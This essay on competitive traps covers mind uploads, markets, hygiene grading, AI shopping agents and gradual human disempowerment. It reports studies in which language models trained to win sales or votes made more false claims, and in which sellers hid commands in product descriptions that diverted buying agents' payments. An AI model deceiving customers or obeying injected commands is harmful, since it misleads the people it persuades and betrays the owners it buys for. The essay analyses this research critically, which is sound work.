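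A merged group that outperformed individuals would put pressure on everyone else to merge. But someone who made herself permanently content and did the bare minimum to survive would be easy to outcompete. Such contentment might tempt people individually, but it would not spread through competitive advantage, so it is not a multipolar trap.

### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

One of the more serious losses on Sotala's list comes from the "mindless outsourcers" scenario in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In it, uploads (Bostrom's term for ems) replace parts of their own minds with specialised programs. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to express her thoughts, and finally an executive module to examine her goals and make her decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so there is pressure to standardise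 them. Uploads who still do their own thinking may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and eventually lose out. By the end, perhaps nothing that remains is conscious.

People already use calculators for arithmetic without losing any part of themselves. A shopkeeper who buys one saves nothing by destroying her own sense of number, because her brain needs food whether or not she uses it. An upload, however, pays for the hardware that runs each of its abilities, so once it rents a better version of an ability, deleting the original cuts its costs. A human brain comes as a single package, which is inconvenient but is one of the constraints that protect it.

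Bostrom does not claim that this will happen. He allows that modules might work well together only if a designer tailored each to the others, and that the most efficient bundle might then be about the size of a human mind, but he finds no compelling reason to expect this. Human minds may be the best design only for neurons, which cannot copy a module at will or send large amounts of information from one brain to another. Engineers who could do both might find better designs that are nothing like human minds.

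Besides the chance that employers could inspect an upload's mind directly, he gives two more reasons to doubt that art and play would survive as displays. Many displays in nature, such as the peacock's tail, attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. And some costly displays have little value in themselves. For example, in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

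### Objections

The first premise of Sotala's argument is open to doubt, since a trait can outlast its original use or acquire a new one. Friendship might have begun as a way to survive in a small band, but it could still help engineers work together. One reader of his essay observed that human development has gone the other way so far, which is true of the comforts and freedoms of the past few centuries. The reader also asked why we should prefer our present nature to whatever follows it, given how hard life often is.

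Sotala does not oppose all change. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked what would be wrong with gradually growing an artificial extension of the brain. Sotala, in *[Link] Technology will destroy human nature* replied that this would not be particularly bad, because it would leave most constraints in place. He fears a world of replicators that care about nothing except copying themselves and may not even be conscious. His argument is therefore strongest when many constraints disappear together, and it gives little reason to reject a hearing implant.

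Another reader thought people would refuse to give up what makes them human. Parents are attached to the human form, and buyers often value art because a person made it by hand. This answers the third premise only if nearly everyone refuses and those who don't refuse can't multiply quickly. A few parents who made radical choices would change little while reproduction is slow, but if minds could copy themselves, a single exception might multiply enough to make everyone else's refusal ineffective.

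Several readers pointed out that narrow efficiency can also be dangerous, because a population fitted closely to one set of conditions is more likely to die out when they change. An intelligent being would know that it needs variety to face the unexpected, which would favour minds with a wide range of abilities. But variety helps only when conditions change, while maintaining unused abilities always takes resources, so a specialist could eliminate its rivals before its weakness showed. The generalists who survived might also lack the traits we care about. One participant remarked that a future of mindless replicators, spread through space and protected against every disaster, would still be horrifying.

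A more hopeful objection is that enhancement could help people escape traps by improving their judgement and cooperation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos divided volunteers into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated games against others in their group. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal brings a quick gain and a later loss, the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more. If making people more intelligent had the same effect, it would strengthen coordination.

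But these players met the same partner several times and could punish betrayal. A runner who faces a rival once, with no drug test, still gains $20,000 by doping, and greater intelligence will only help him notice this sooner. The differences between the groups were also much larger than the few points that embryo selection can offer. The stimulants in the knapsack experiment made people's choices less systematic.

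Bostrom suggests that altering minds could help more directly. If people could inspect one another's motives and control their own, they might commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they had. The two runners could then promise not to dope, and each would know the other would keep the promise, without tests or fines. But a slave-owner could use the same technology to make his slaves want to stay.

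## Customer demand as a restraint on firms

A firm that hires free workers and sells to free customers needs their consent, which it keeps only by offering them something better than they could get elsewhere. A slave-owner, by contrast, has to respect only his slaves' physical limits. Alexander credits the need for consent with the success of capitalist democracies over other systems.

Suppose a coffee roaster can save 10 cents a pound by using stale beans, but the coffee is then worth 50 cents a pound less to his customers. If they notice and can buy from another roaster, he must lower his price by 50 cents to keep them, so he ends up 40 cents a pound worse off. Competition forces the roaster to keep his coffee fresh because his customers will pay for freshness, but it forces a clothing maker to cut wages because his customers won't pay more so that workers can earn more.

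More generally, suppose a cut in quality saves a firm *k*, harms its buyers by *h* and harms everyone else by *e*. Let *p* be the fraction of the buyers' harm that the firm loses in revenue. The cut is profitable if *k* is greater than *ph*, and it does more harm than good if *k* is less than *h* + *e*. Harmful cuts are therefore profitable when:

*ph* < *k* < *h* + *e*

If *p* is 1 and *e* is zero, no cut falls in this range. That requires three conditions:

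- Buyers know what they are getting.
- They have real alternatives.
- Nobody outside the trade bears a cost that the firm doesn't pay for.

Customers' ignorance and lack of alternatives both lower *p*. Once *p* is below 20 percent, the roaster gains by using stale beans. Workers' protection depends on similar conditions, since they need to know how dangerous a job is and have another job they could take.

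### The coffee plantation

Alexander's coffee plantation is in Ethiopia and competes desperately with others to sell to Americans. It has to keep both its buyers and its pickers. He describes four cases of uncoupling, which happens when winning a competition no longer requires satisfying the people the competition used to serve.

In one example, coffee plantations discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes coffee drinkers ill. The government has not yet regulated it, and customer demand doesn't restrain its use because the drinkers don't know about it. If the pesticide saves 10 cents a pound, a plantation that refuses to use it must charge 10 cents more for coffee that looks and tastes the same. Competition may pass the saving on to the drinkers, but the harm to their health far outweighs it. Technology can also restore the restraint, since a cheap test for residues would let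 buyers avoid the contaminated coffee. The harm continues until such a test is available, which could take decades if the illness is slow to appear.

In the next case, a baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, so workers lack alternatives. A picker who objects to a pay cut knows that four other people want her job, and the plantation can lower wages and worsen conditions to the limit of what workers can physically endure. New technology plays no part in this. If workers became scarce again, as they may where birth rates have fallen, the plantation would once more have to offer better pay and conditions to keep them.

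The blog Nintil, which published *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, is more optimistic about workers. It argues that people want different things from a job, so a firm that demands long hours for high pay eventually runs out of willing recruits and must offer other terms to grow. It adds that sweatshops, though they pay badly, pay more than the other jobs open to their workers. Both points can be true without contradicting Alexander, because an employer only has to offer something better than a worker's next-best option, and a job can meet that standard and still be bad if the other options are terrible.

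Alexander's third case is a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person. The plantation dismisses its pickers, even if they know everything about the job and no outsider is harmed. The three conditions govern the terms on which people trade, but they assume that the firm needs these people at all, and the robot removes that need. Pickers who can find equally good work elsewhere lose little. If robots take that work too, the pickers lose their wages and with them their influence as customers.

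The fourth case concerns values that neither buyers nor workers hold. The plantation may stand on the habitat of a rare bird or the burial ground of another tribe, or it may add to global warming. It then harms others without compensating them, and better-informed buyers would not prevent this unless they cared about the harm.

Some coffee drinkers pay extra for beans from farms that preserve habitat, but they face the fish farmers' problem. Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to protect the bird's grove, and each of 10,000 drinkers would pay up to $1 a year to save it. If everyone paid 10 cents, the grove would survive and each drinker would be 90 cents better off. One drinker's 10 cents, however, protects only a ten-thousandth of the grove, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. She will pay if she values doing her part, but her interest in the bird alone gives her almost no reason to.

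### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County provides a test of whether information can restore the link between profit and quality. Inspectors had long scored restaurants for cleanliness, but diners could see little of the kitchen. In 1998 the county introduced letter-grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Dirty restaurants seem to have improved, because diners moving to cleaner ones did not account for all of the health gain.

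In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader challenged the original estimate that hospitalizations fell 20 percent, which was based on a comparison with the rest of California. They pointed out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards appeared. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement, so the end of the outbreak could explain it. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

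That dispute concerns hospital records, so it does not directly affect the evidence on scores and customers. But scores may have risen partly because inspectors who know that a B will drive customers away grade more generously. The response of customers is the best evidence that the cards raised *p*. It is uncertain whether the cards also made people healthier.

Before the cards, a restaurant's reputation gave it some reason to stay clean. In the magazine Choices, Jin and Leslie report that chain restaurants were cleaner on average than independent ones, since one dirty branch can damage the whole chain's name. Franchised branches tended to be dirtier than company-run ones. A franchisee who neglects the kitchen keeps all the savings but shares the harm to the chain's reputation with every other branch.

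A suburban restaurant that depends on regulars also has more to lose from disappointing a customer than a motorway restaurant serving travellers who will never return. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that restaurants' incentives to stay clean varied with how many repeat customers a region had. Hygiene grade cards still brought a significant improvement beyond the effect of these incentives, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

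In theory, restaurants might publish their hygiene grades voluntarily. Diners should suspect a restaurant that hides its grade, so those with an A should post it, then those with a B should post theirs to avoid being taken for a C, until only the worst stay silent. Maricopa County in Arizona adopted voluntary grades in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues report that only 58 percent of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Among restaurants with an A, the cleaner ones were less likely to post. The study's preferred explanation is that some excellent restaurants stay silent to show that they have no need to boast. A diner therefore cannot tell whether a missing grade is good or bad. Customer demand may then depend on coordination, such as a rule that every restaurant must display its grade, to give buyers information that restaurants would not supply on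 their own.

### Products that users wish did not exist

Even well-informed customers may buy something that leaves them worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 college students. Using choices with money at stake, they measured the payment a student would need to deactivate a TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while other students kept theirs, then what the student would pay or accept if the others deactivated too.

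On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok alone and $47 to leave Instagram alone. But they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Taking a month in which nobody has an account as zero, the averages imply roughly these values for a user:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an account | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone has an account | −$28 | −$10 |
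| Everyone else has an account | −$87 | −$57 |

So a student may keep TikTok because having it is worth $59 more to her than being left out, even though she would prefer that nobody had it. Students without accounts felt similarly and would have paid $67 for the others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram.

These students knew what TikTok was like and could choose other apps. The condition about harm to others failed, and the people harmed were mostly fellow customers, since each new account made it worse not to have one. A company that looks only at how many people use its product, or at what they would pay to keep it, cannot tell whether they are glad to have it or use it to avoid being left out. It can even profit from making non-users feel more excluded.

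Not all users were worse off because these apps existed. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users were. The experiment also involved only a four-week break among students, which is too short for people to build the other ways of keeping in touch that they would have had if the apps had never existed. It is strong evidence that people can want to use a product and still wish it were gone, but weaker evidence of how large the permanent loss is.

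### Language models trained to win customers

A firm that can test thousands of sales pitches will find the ones people respond to, whether or not they are true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a paper named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a firm trains a language model this way. They used two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated competitions.

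In the sales competition, the model saw descriptions of 1,024 electronic products and wrote two pitches for each. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different life stories, who compared the pitches, gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained the first model on the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' thoughts. The other competitions worked the same way, with campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies and social media posts based on news articles.

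El and Zou then ran contests between each trained model and its untrained original, using new products, candidates and articles. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 percent of these contests. After the second kind of training, Llama won 55.9 percent of the sales contests and 54.9 percent of the elections. Qwen won 57.5 percent of the contests for attention on social media but only 50.5 percent of the sales contests.

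A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after the second kind of training.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
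| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. In the one exception, Llama's posts became more accurate.

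The paper's abstract overstates how closely higher sales were tied to deception. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different kinds of training. Llama gained 6.3 points in sales with 5.7 percent more misleading claims under one kind, and 5.9 points with 14 percent more under the other. Misleading pitches were also rare to begin with, so for Llama a 14 percent increase meant about 27 in 1,024 instead of 23.

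The extra false claims were too few to explain much of the increase in sales. Llama's misleading pitches rose by a net 0.3 percentage points, which would account for only about 0.3 points of its 5.9-point gain even if each extra one had turned a certain defeat into a certain victory. Qwen's misleading claims rose by 40 percent while its sales barely changed. Most of the improvement presumably came from style, and the falsehoods may have been a by-product that a firm could remove without losing many sales. The experiment shows that training for sales can make a model less truthful, but it does not show that a truthful model would sell less.

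The simulated customers also could not detect lies. They saw the two pitches without the original product description, never received the product, and could not return it or write a review. In the formula's terms, El and Zou had set *p* for false claims close to zero, as in Alexander's pesticide case. They acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and might punish fabrications, which could reduce the problem.

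The researchers tested one result on people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred those from the trained Llama in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated figure. This supports the claim that a model can learn from artificial customers what real ones like, but it does not show how many would still be satisfied after the product arrived.

The harms also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou described people by age, income and other demographics instead of life stories, the trained models still won more contests. Misleading sales claims rose by 18 percent on average and populism by 19 percent, but campaign disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly rarer. The reported margins of error come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they do not measure how much the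 results would vary if the training were repeated.

The election results are relevant to the political half of Alexander's restraint. He argues that politicians keep lengthening prison terms, even where shorter ones would be better policy, because a single crime by someone they released could end their careers. Like customers, voters reward what they can see and remember. A candidate's statement is even harder to check than a sales pitch, since a voter cannot try out both candidates and keep the better one. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through the company's service, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

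### AI agents that shop for people

Buyers can use the same technology. A person choosing a kettle might have the patience to compare only three models. A shopping agent, an AI program that searches and buys on someone's behalf, could read every review of 300 models and ask sellers about details missing from their websites. In principle, such agents would improve both information and alternatives, and so raise *p*.

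In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues tested what influences AI agents' choices of products. They built a mock shopping site and had three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose products on it. They randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews, position and labels over nearly 4,000 choices per model, so that they could measure the effect of each feature separately.

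In some ways the agents were sensible customers. They preferred products that were cheaper and had better ratings and more reviews. A 1 percent rise in price reduced a product's sales by about 1.6 to 2.2 percent, roughly the same as for human shoppers. The agents were also wary of advertising, and a "sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent.

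But the agents also responded strongly to features that give little or no information about quality. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner of the page, and about five times as often when it was in the best places in the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did not reduce the effect much. For a product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" label from the platform raised that chance to 20 percent with GPT-4.1, 24 percent with Claude and 43 percent with Gemini. The table shows how much more a seller could charge with each advantage without losing sales.

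| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row instead of second | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

A seller who could charge 65 to 138 percent more with a label has a strong motive to get one, and the platform decides who does. The agents' trust in the label helps buyers if the platform awards it to the best product, but if the platform in effect sells the label, the agents will spend their owners' money on what amounts to advertising. Buyers have some defence, because agents told to prioritise price were more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label.

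Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to the agents. In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. They compared 200 shopping trips before the change with 200 after it. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. In three-quarters of the cases the rewrite made no statistically significant difference, but some gains were large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad.

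The mousepad had not changed, so its buyers gained nothing unless the new description corrected a mistake the agent had been making. If every seller paid for such a rewrite, much of the benefit might cancel out, as positional advantages do. The experiment changed only one seller at a time, so it could not test this.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by researchers mostly at Microsoft. Customers' AI agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' AI agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order was worth twice its average price to the customer if it met every requirement, such as the right dishes and outdoor seating, and nothing if it missed any. If the average price was $20, a customer who paid it would gain $20 at a suitable restaurant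 and lose $20 at an unsuitable one.

When the market gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its customer's request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, the stronger agents still did better than a shopper who chose the cheapest business offering the right items. This supports the hope that agents can help buyers by asking questions people would not bother to ask.

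However, when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, and a larger number of businesses gives a buyer real alternatives only if the buyer compares them.

The agents were also too quick to accept an offer. They chose the first proposal to arrive 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never the third, which usually gave the first a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Where agents behave like this, a restaurant gains more from answering a second sooner than from cooking better food. Restaurants still have to compete for customers, but they are rewarded for speed that the customers never asked for. Rivals must then buy faster systems too, which doesn't improve the diners' meals.

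The platform might remove this race by holding all offers for one minute and then delivering them together in random order, so that answering faster would bring no advantage. Magentic Marketplace did not test that rule. Its businesses and customers also did not learn from past purchases, whereas in a real market, a diner who got a bad meal could tell her agent never to order there again.

Some sellers in the simulation cheated by claiming awards they had not won, inventing satisfied customers, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hiding commands to the buying agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tricks. GPT-4o and two smaller models were vulnerable, and hidden commands often diverted all of their payments to the cheating seller. Buying agents that use better models may therefore be harder to cheat, at least with tricks that the models' developers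 have anticipated.

A shopping agent is easier to study than a human shopper, because a seller can often run the model behind the agent thousands of times and keep the product description that works best. El and Zou note that a simulated customer would then no longer be a rough substitute for the real one, because the real customer would also be a model. If 40 percent of shoppers used the same agent, a description that exploited a weakness in it could influence all of them at once. The agent's developer could protect them just as quickly by correcting the weakness, although Allouah and colleagues found that model updates can change market shares even when the products stay the same.

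A shopping agent's advantage over a person depends largely on what it does when the seller's page leaves something out. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests one safeguard. It instructs an agent to complete a purchase without bothering the shopper, then records how far the agent goes, from recommending a product to buying it. A second, cheaper model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If it finds that the information does not settle the concern, the agent can at most ask the shopper to confirm.

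A coffee drinker worried about pesticides could use an agent of this kind. When a plantation's page did not mention residues, the agent would stop and ask her, and the plantation would have a reason to publish a test result. But the plantation could publish a false result, and an agent that reads only what sellers write would rely on it. The hygiene cards in Los Angeles avoided this problem because county inspectors assigned the grades after visiting the kitchens.

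## Automation and the bargaining power of workers, buyers and voters

People can bargain with a firm or a government only if it would lose something when they refused to cooperate. The workers on Alexander's coffee plantation lose this power once a robot can pick the beans more cheaply than they can.

A government's need for its citizens can weaken in the same way. Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and adds $50,000 to what a child earns over a lifetime. At a 30 percent tax rate, the government gets back $15,000, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for the school. If machines later do most of the skilled work, the same year of schooling might add only $20,000 to earnings and bring in $6,000 in tax, so the ruler would save money by closing the school. An elected government might keep it open, but only because parents vote.

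Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to the economy, the state and culture. They argue that all three serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because all three need human work and thought to run. That dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI ends it, people could lose their influence even if no AI system seizes power.

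### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of what is produced. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to change this. Firms that keep people making decisions may lose to firms that let faster AI systems decide. Investors will prefer businesses that use AI workers, because these can be copied.

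Employers also pay taxes and contributions on human workers that they don't pay on machines. If a worker earns $30 an hour and her employer pays another $10 in taxes, the firm saves money by replacing her with a machine that costs $35 an hour. It does so even though the machine costs more before tax. A government could remove this pressure by taxing both equally.

Expectations can speed up automation. A student who thinks that AI will soon translate better than she can won't spend five years learning Japanese. If enough students agree with her, firms will run short of translators and buy the software sooner.

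Higher living standards could hide the loss of influence. Suppose total output rises from 100 to 1,000 while people's share of spending falls from 70 percent to 10 percent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| People's share of spending | 70% | 10% |
| What people buy | 70 | 100 |
| What other buyers take | 30 | 900 |
| Land people can afford, out of 100 acres | 70 | 10 |

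At unchanged prices, people's purchases rise 43 percent, from 70 to 100, but people direct only a tenth of production instead of most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People would buy less than before only if their share fell below 7 percent.

The last row shows how people could still become poorer in some respects. It assumes that a fifth of all spending goes on land and that nobody can make more of it. People used to spend 14 and get 70 acres, but now they spend 20 and get only 10 acres because other buyers have bid up the price. To grow as much food as before, they would need harvests seven times as large per acre. The worst case the paper describes is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich.

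But consumer spending is an imperfect measure of influence. People also direct business investment and government purchases, which make up most of the other 30 percent of the American economy. If human owners still controlled the 900 in the example and were using it to build things they would enjoy later, they would have postponed their spending without giving up control. So the danger depends on whether people still ultimately control the rest of the economy.

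### An economy without people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customer is a mother driving her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Such an economy could keep growing for centuries without benefiting anyone.

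Alexander illustrates the idea with two companies, one that uses steel to make mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever without a human customer. For this to work, a robot must yield more steel in its lifetime than it takes to build one. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and yields 12, the two companies can expand by a fifth with each generation of robots. If it yields only 8, they shrink unless someone outside keeps paying them. A real version would also have to supply its own energy, chips and repairs, and Alexander says he doesn't know whether a whole economy could do it.

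He raises a strong objection to his own idea. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person. Every chain of shareholders should too. Nobody gains by paying for a loop of companies that serves no people, so such a loop would have to form by accident.

It might happen through small errors that build up over a long chain of companies. If each company puts 99 percent of its effort into what its customer wants and wastes the rest, only 37 percent of the effort still serves the final customer after a hundred companies. At 95 percent, less than 1 percent does. But a customer who notices the waste can change suppliers, so the errors would build up only where nobody in the chain could detect them.

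Alexander also worries about companies that no government can regulate. He imagines a ride-hailing app that runs itself, collects its fees in cryptocurrency and pays a bounty to anyone who lends it a computer. If the police arrested the programmer, the app would keep running, and he thinks they would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop it. This overstates the difficulty, because drivers use public roads and heavy fines for a few of them might scare off the rest. A company that dealt only with other software would be harder to regulate.

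Alexander doesn't expect the future to look like this. He thinks a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around automated companies.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Automation could affect what people earn long before an economy has no use for them. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers. If output per worker doubles from 100 to 200 while workers' share falls from 60 percent to 45 percent, the average wage rises from 60 to 90. If output per worker doubles again but the share drops to 10 percent, the average wage falls to 40.

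The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied what determines which of these outcomes occurs in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. In their model, work consists of tasks of differing complexity, and machines take over the simpler ones first. Wages depend on a race between automation, which leaves workers competing for fewer tasks, and investment, which gives them more equipment. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it.

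Wages can collapse even before machines can do everything, if automation outpaces investment. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified version of this, in which wages grow at first and then crash while there are still some tasks that only people do. Rising wages therefore don't prove that workers are safe.

In an earlier paper, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider what happens when machines both replace workers and multiply quickly. Competition for scarce resources could then make basic necessities too expensive for people, who might also be too weak to defend their property.

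The labour market in 2026 gives some support to both sides. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that firms will first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. That fits the first step. But the title of their report begins "No Widespread Displacement", and young people who don't find work in one occupation may find it in another. A gap between groups of young workers also can't show that firms will go on to lay off more senior staff.

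Research on programmers suggests why most jobs have survived so far. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Writing code is one part of producing software, and the other parts seem to have limited releases. Those parts resemble the tenth hour of the job that AI agents could not finish without a person.

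### Who owns the machines

If wages do collapse, people could still live off their wealth. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask who would own that wealth. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality keeps growing unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys it. Rich people save more and earn higher returns, so their fortunes outgrow everyone else's.

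Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital needs workers. A person who owns a thousand hammers gains little from another if nobody is there to use it, while each carpenter becomes more valuable. Robots that can swing hammers would remove this limit.

Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1 percent more expensive relative to machines. In the standard model, with capital *K* and labour *L*:

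capital's income / workers' income = *c*(*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here *c* is a constant. Adding machines raises workers' share of income if σ is below 1 and lowers it if σ is above 1. In the table, workers start with 60 percent of income, and capital per worker then increases tenfold.

| σ | Workers' share afterwards | Output per worker | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | up 56% | up 144% |
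| 1 | 60% | up 151% | up 151% |
| 2 | 32% | up 248% | up 86% |

When σ is 2, workers' share of income falls by almost half, but their wages still rise by 86 percent. If capital kept growing, their share would approach zero while their wages continued to rise, so a vanishing share doesn't by itself make workers poor. Wages fall when machines take over tasks that previously only people could do, as in Korinek and Suh's model, or when the owners of machines outbid people for land and energy.

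If labor's share of income vanished, however, ownership would matter far more. Suppose two families each have $1 million invested at 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of its returns, so its fortune grows at 8 percent. After 50 years the first family has $117 million and the second has $47 million. A family with no investments would have no returns to reinvest. Patel expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors to end up controlling everything, including other galaxies.

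The economist Brian Albrecht examined two of the essay's claims in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026): that workers' share will go to zero, and that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He found that the debate treated several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

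Each of these can change the result. Suppose the owners of computers receive 70 out of every 100 in income but must spend 30 of it replacing worn-out machines. They have 40 left, against the workers' 30, so their share of what people can spend is 57 percent instead of 70. A tax on capital can also hurt workers. In the table, wages rise in every row because firms have bought more machines, so a tax that discourages those purchases would hold wages back. This objection weakens as machines replace workers more completely, because wages then depend less on the number of machines.

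A tax in only one country would also encourage investors to move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax to reduce inequality, but every country would gain by staying out and attracting the others' capital. Alexander includes this race to undercut taxes among his traps.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One relevant assumption is that owners will keep control of what they own. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that England's landed aristocracy held most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began. Their land kept them comfortable, but they lost power to the entrepreneurs who controlled the factories.

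The aristocrats lost ground to other people, who had their own reasons to preserve property law. Owners in an automated economy, like the human shareholders in Hanson's em economy, would need a state willing to enforce their claims.

### A state that doesn't need its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues write that governments depend on their citizens for money, force and administration. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed people to pay taxes and fight. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and he can't treat them or their families too badly without risking a coup.

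AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. If most tax comes from automated companies, a government loses less revenue when its citizens are poor or uneducated. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people who could refuse an order. A ruler who needs twenty drone operators instead of 200,000 soldiers can hand-pick them all for loyalty. If AI systems write and interpret the law, citizens and even legislators may no longer understand the rules they live under.

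Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare such a government to a rentier state, one that lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Citizens of rentier states are often poorer than the national income would suggest, because rulers can get rich without them. Drago argues that companies and governments living on AI would likewise see no return on preparing people for work. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series, focuses less on inequality between people than on the risk that society as a whole would have less reason to care about people and that those already in power would be harder to remove.

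The comparison depends on oil making governments worse, which political scientists dispute. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that such a comparison misses. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that they didn't generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals.

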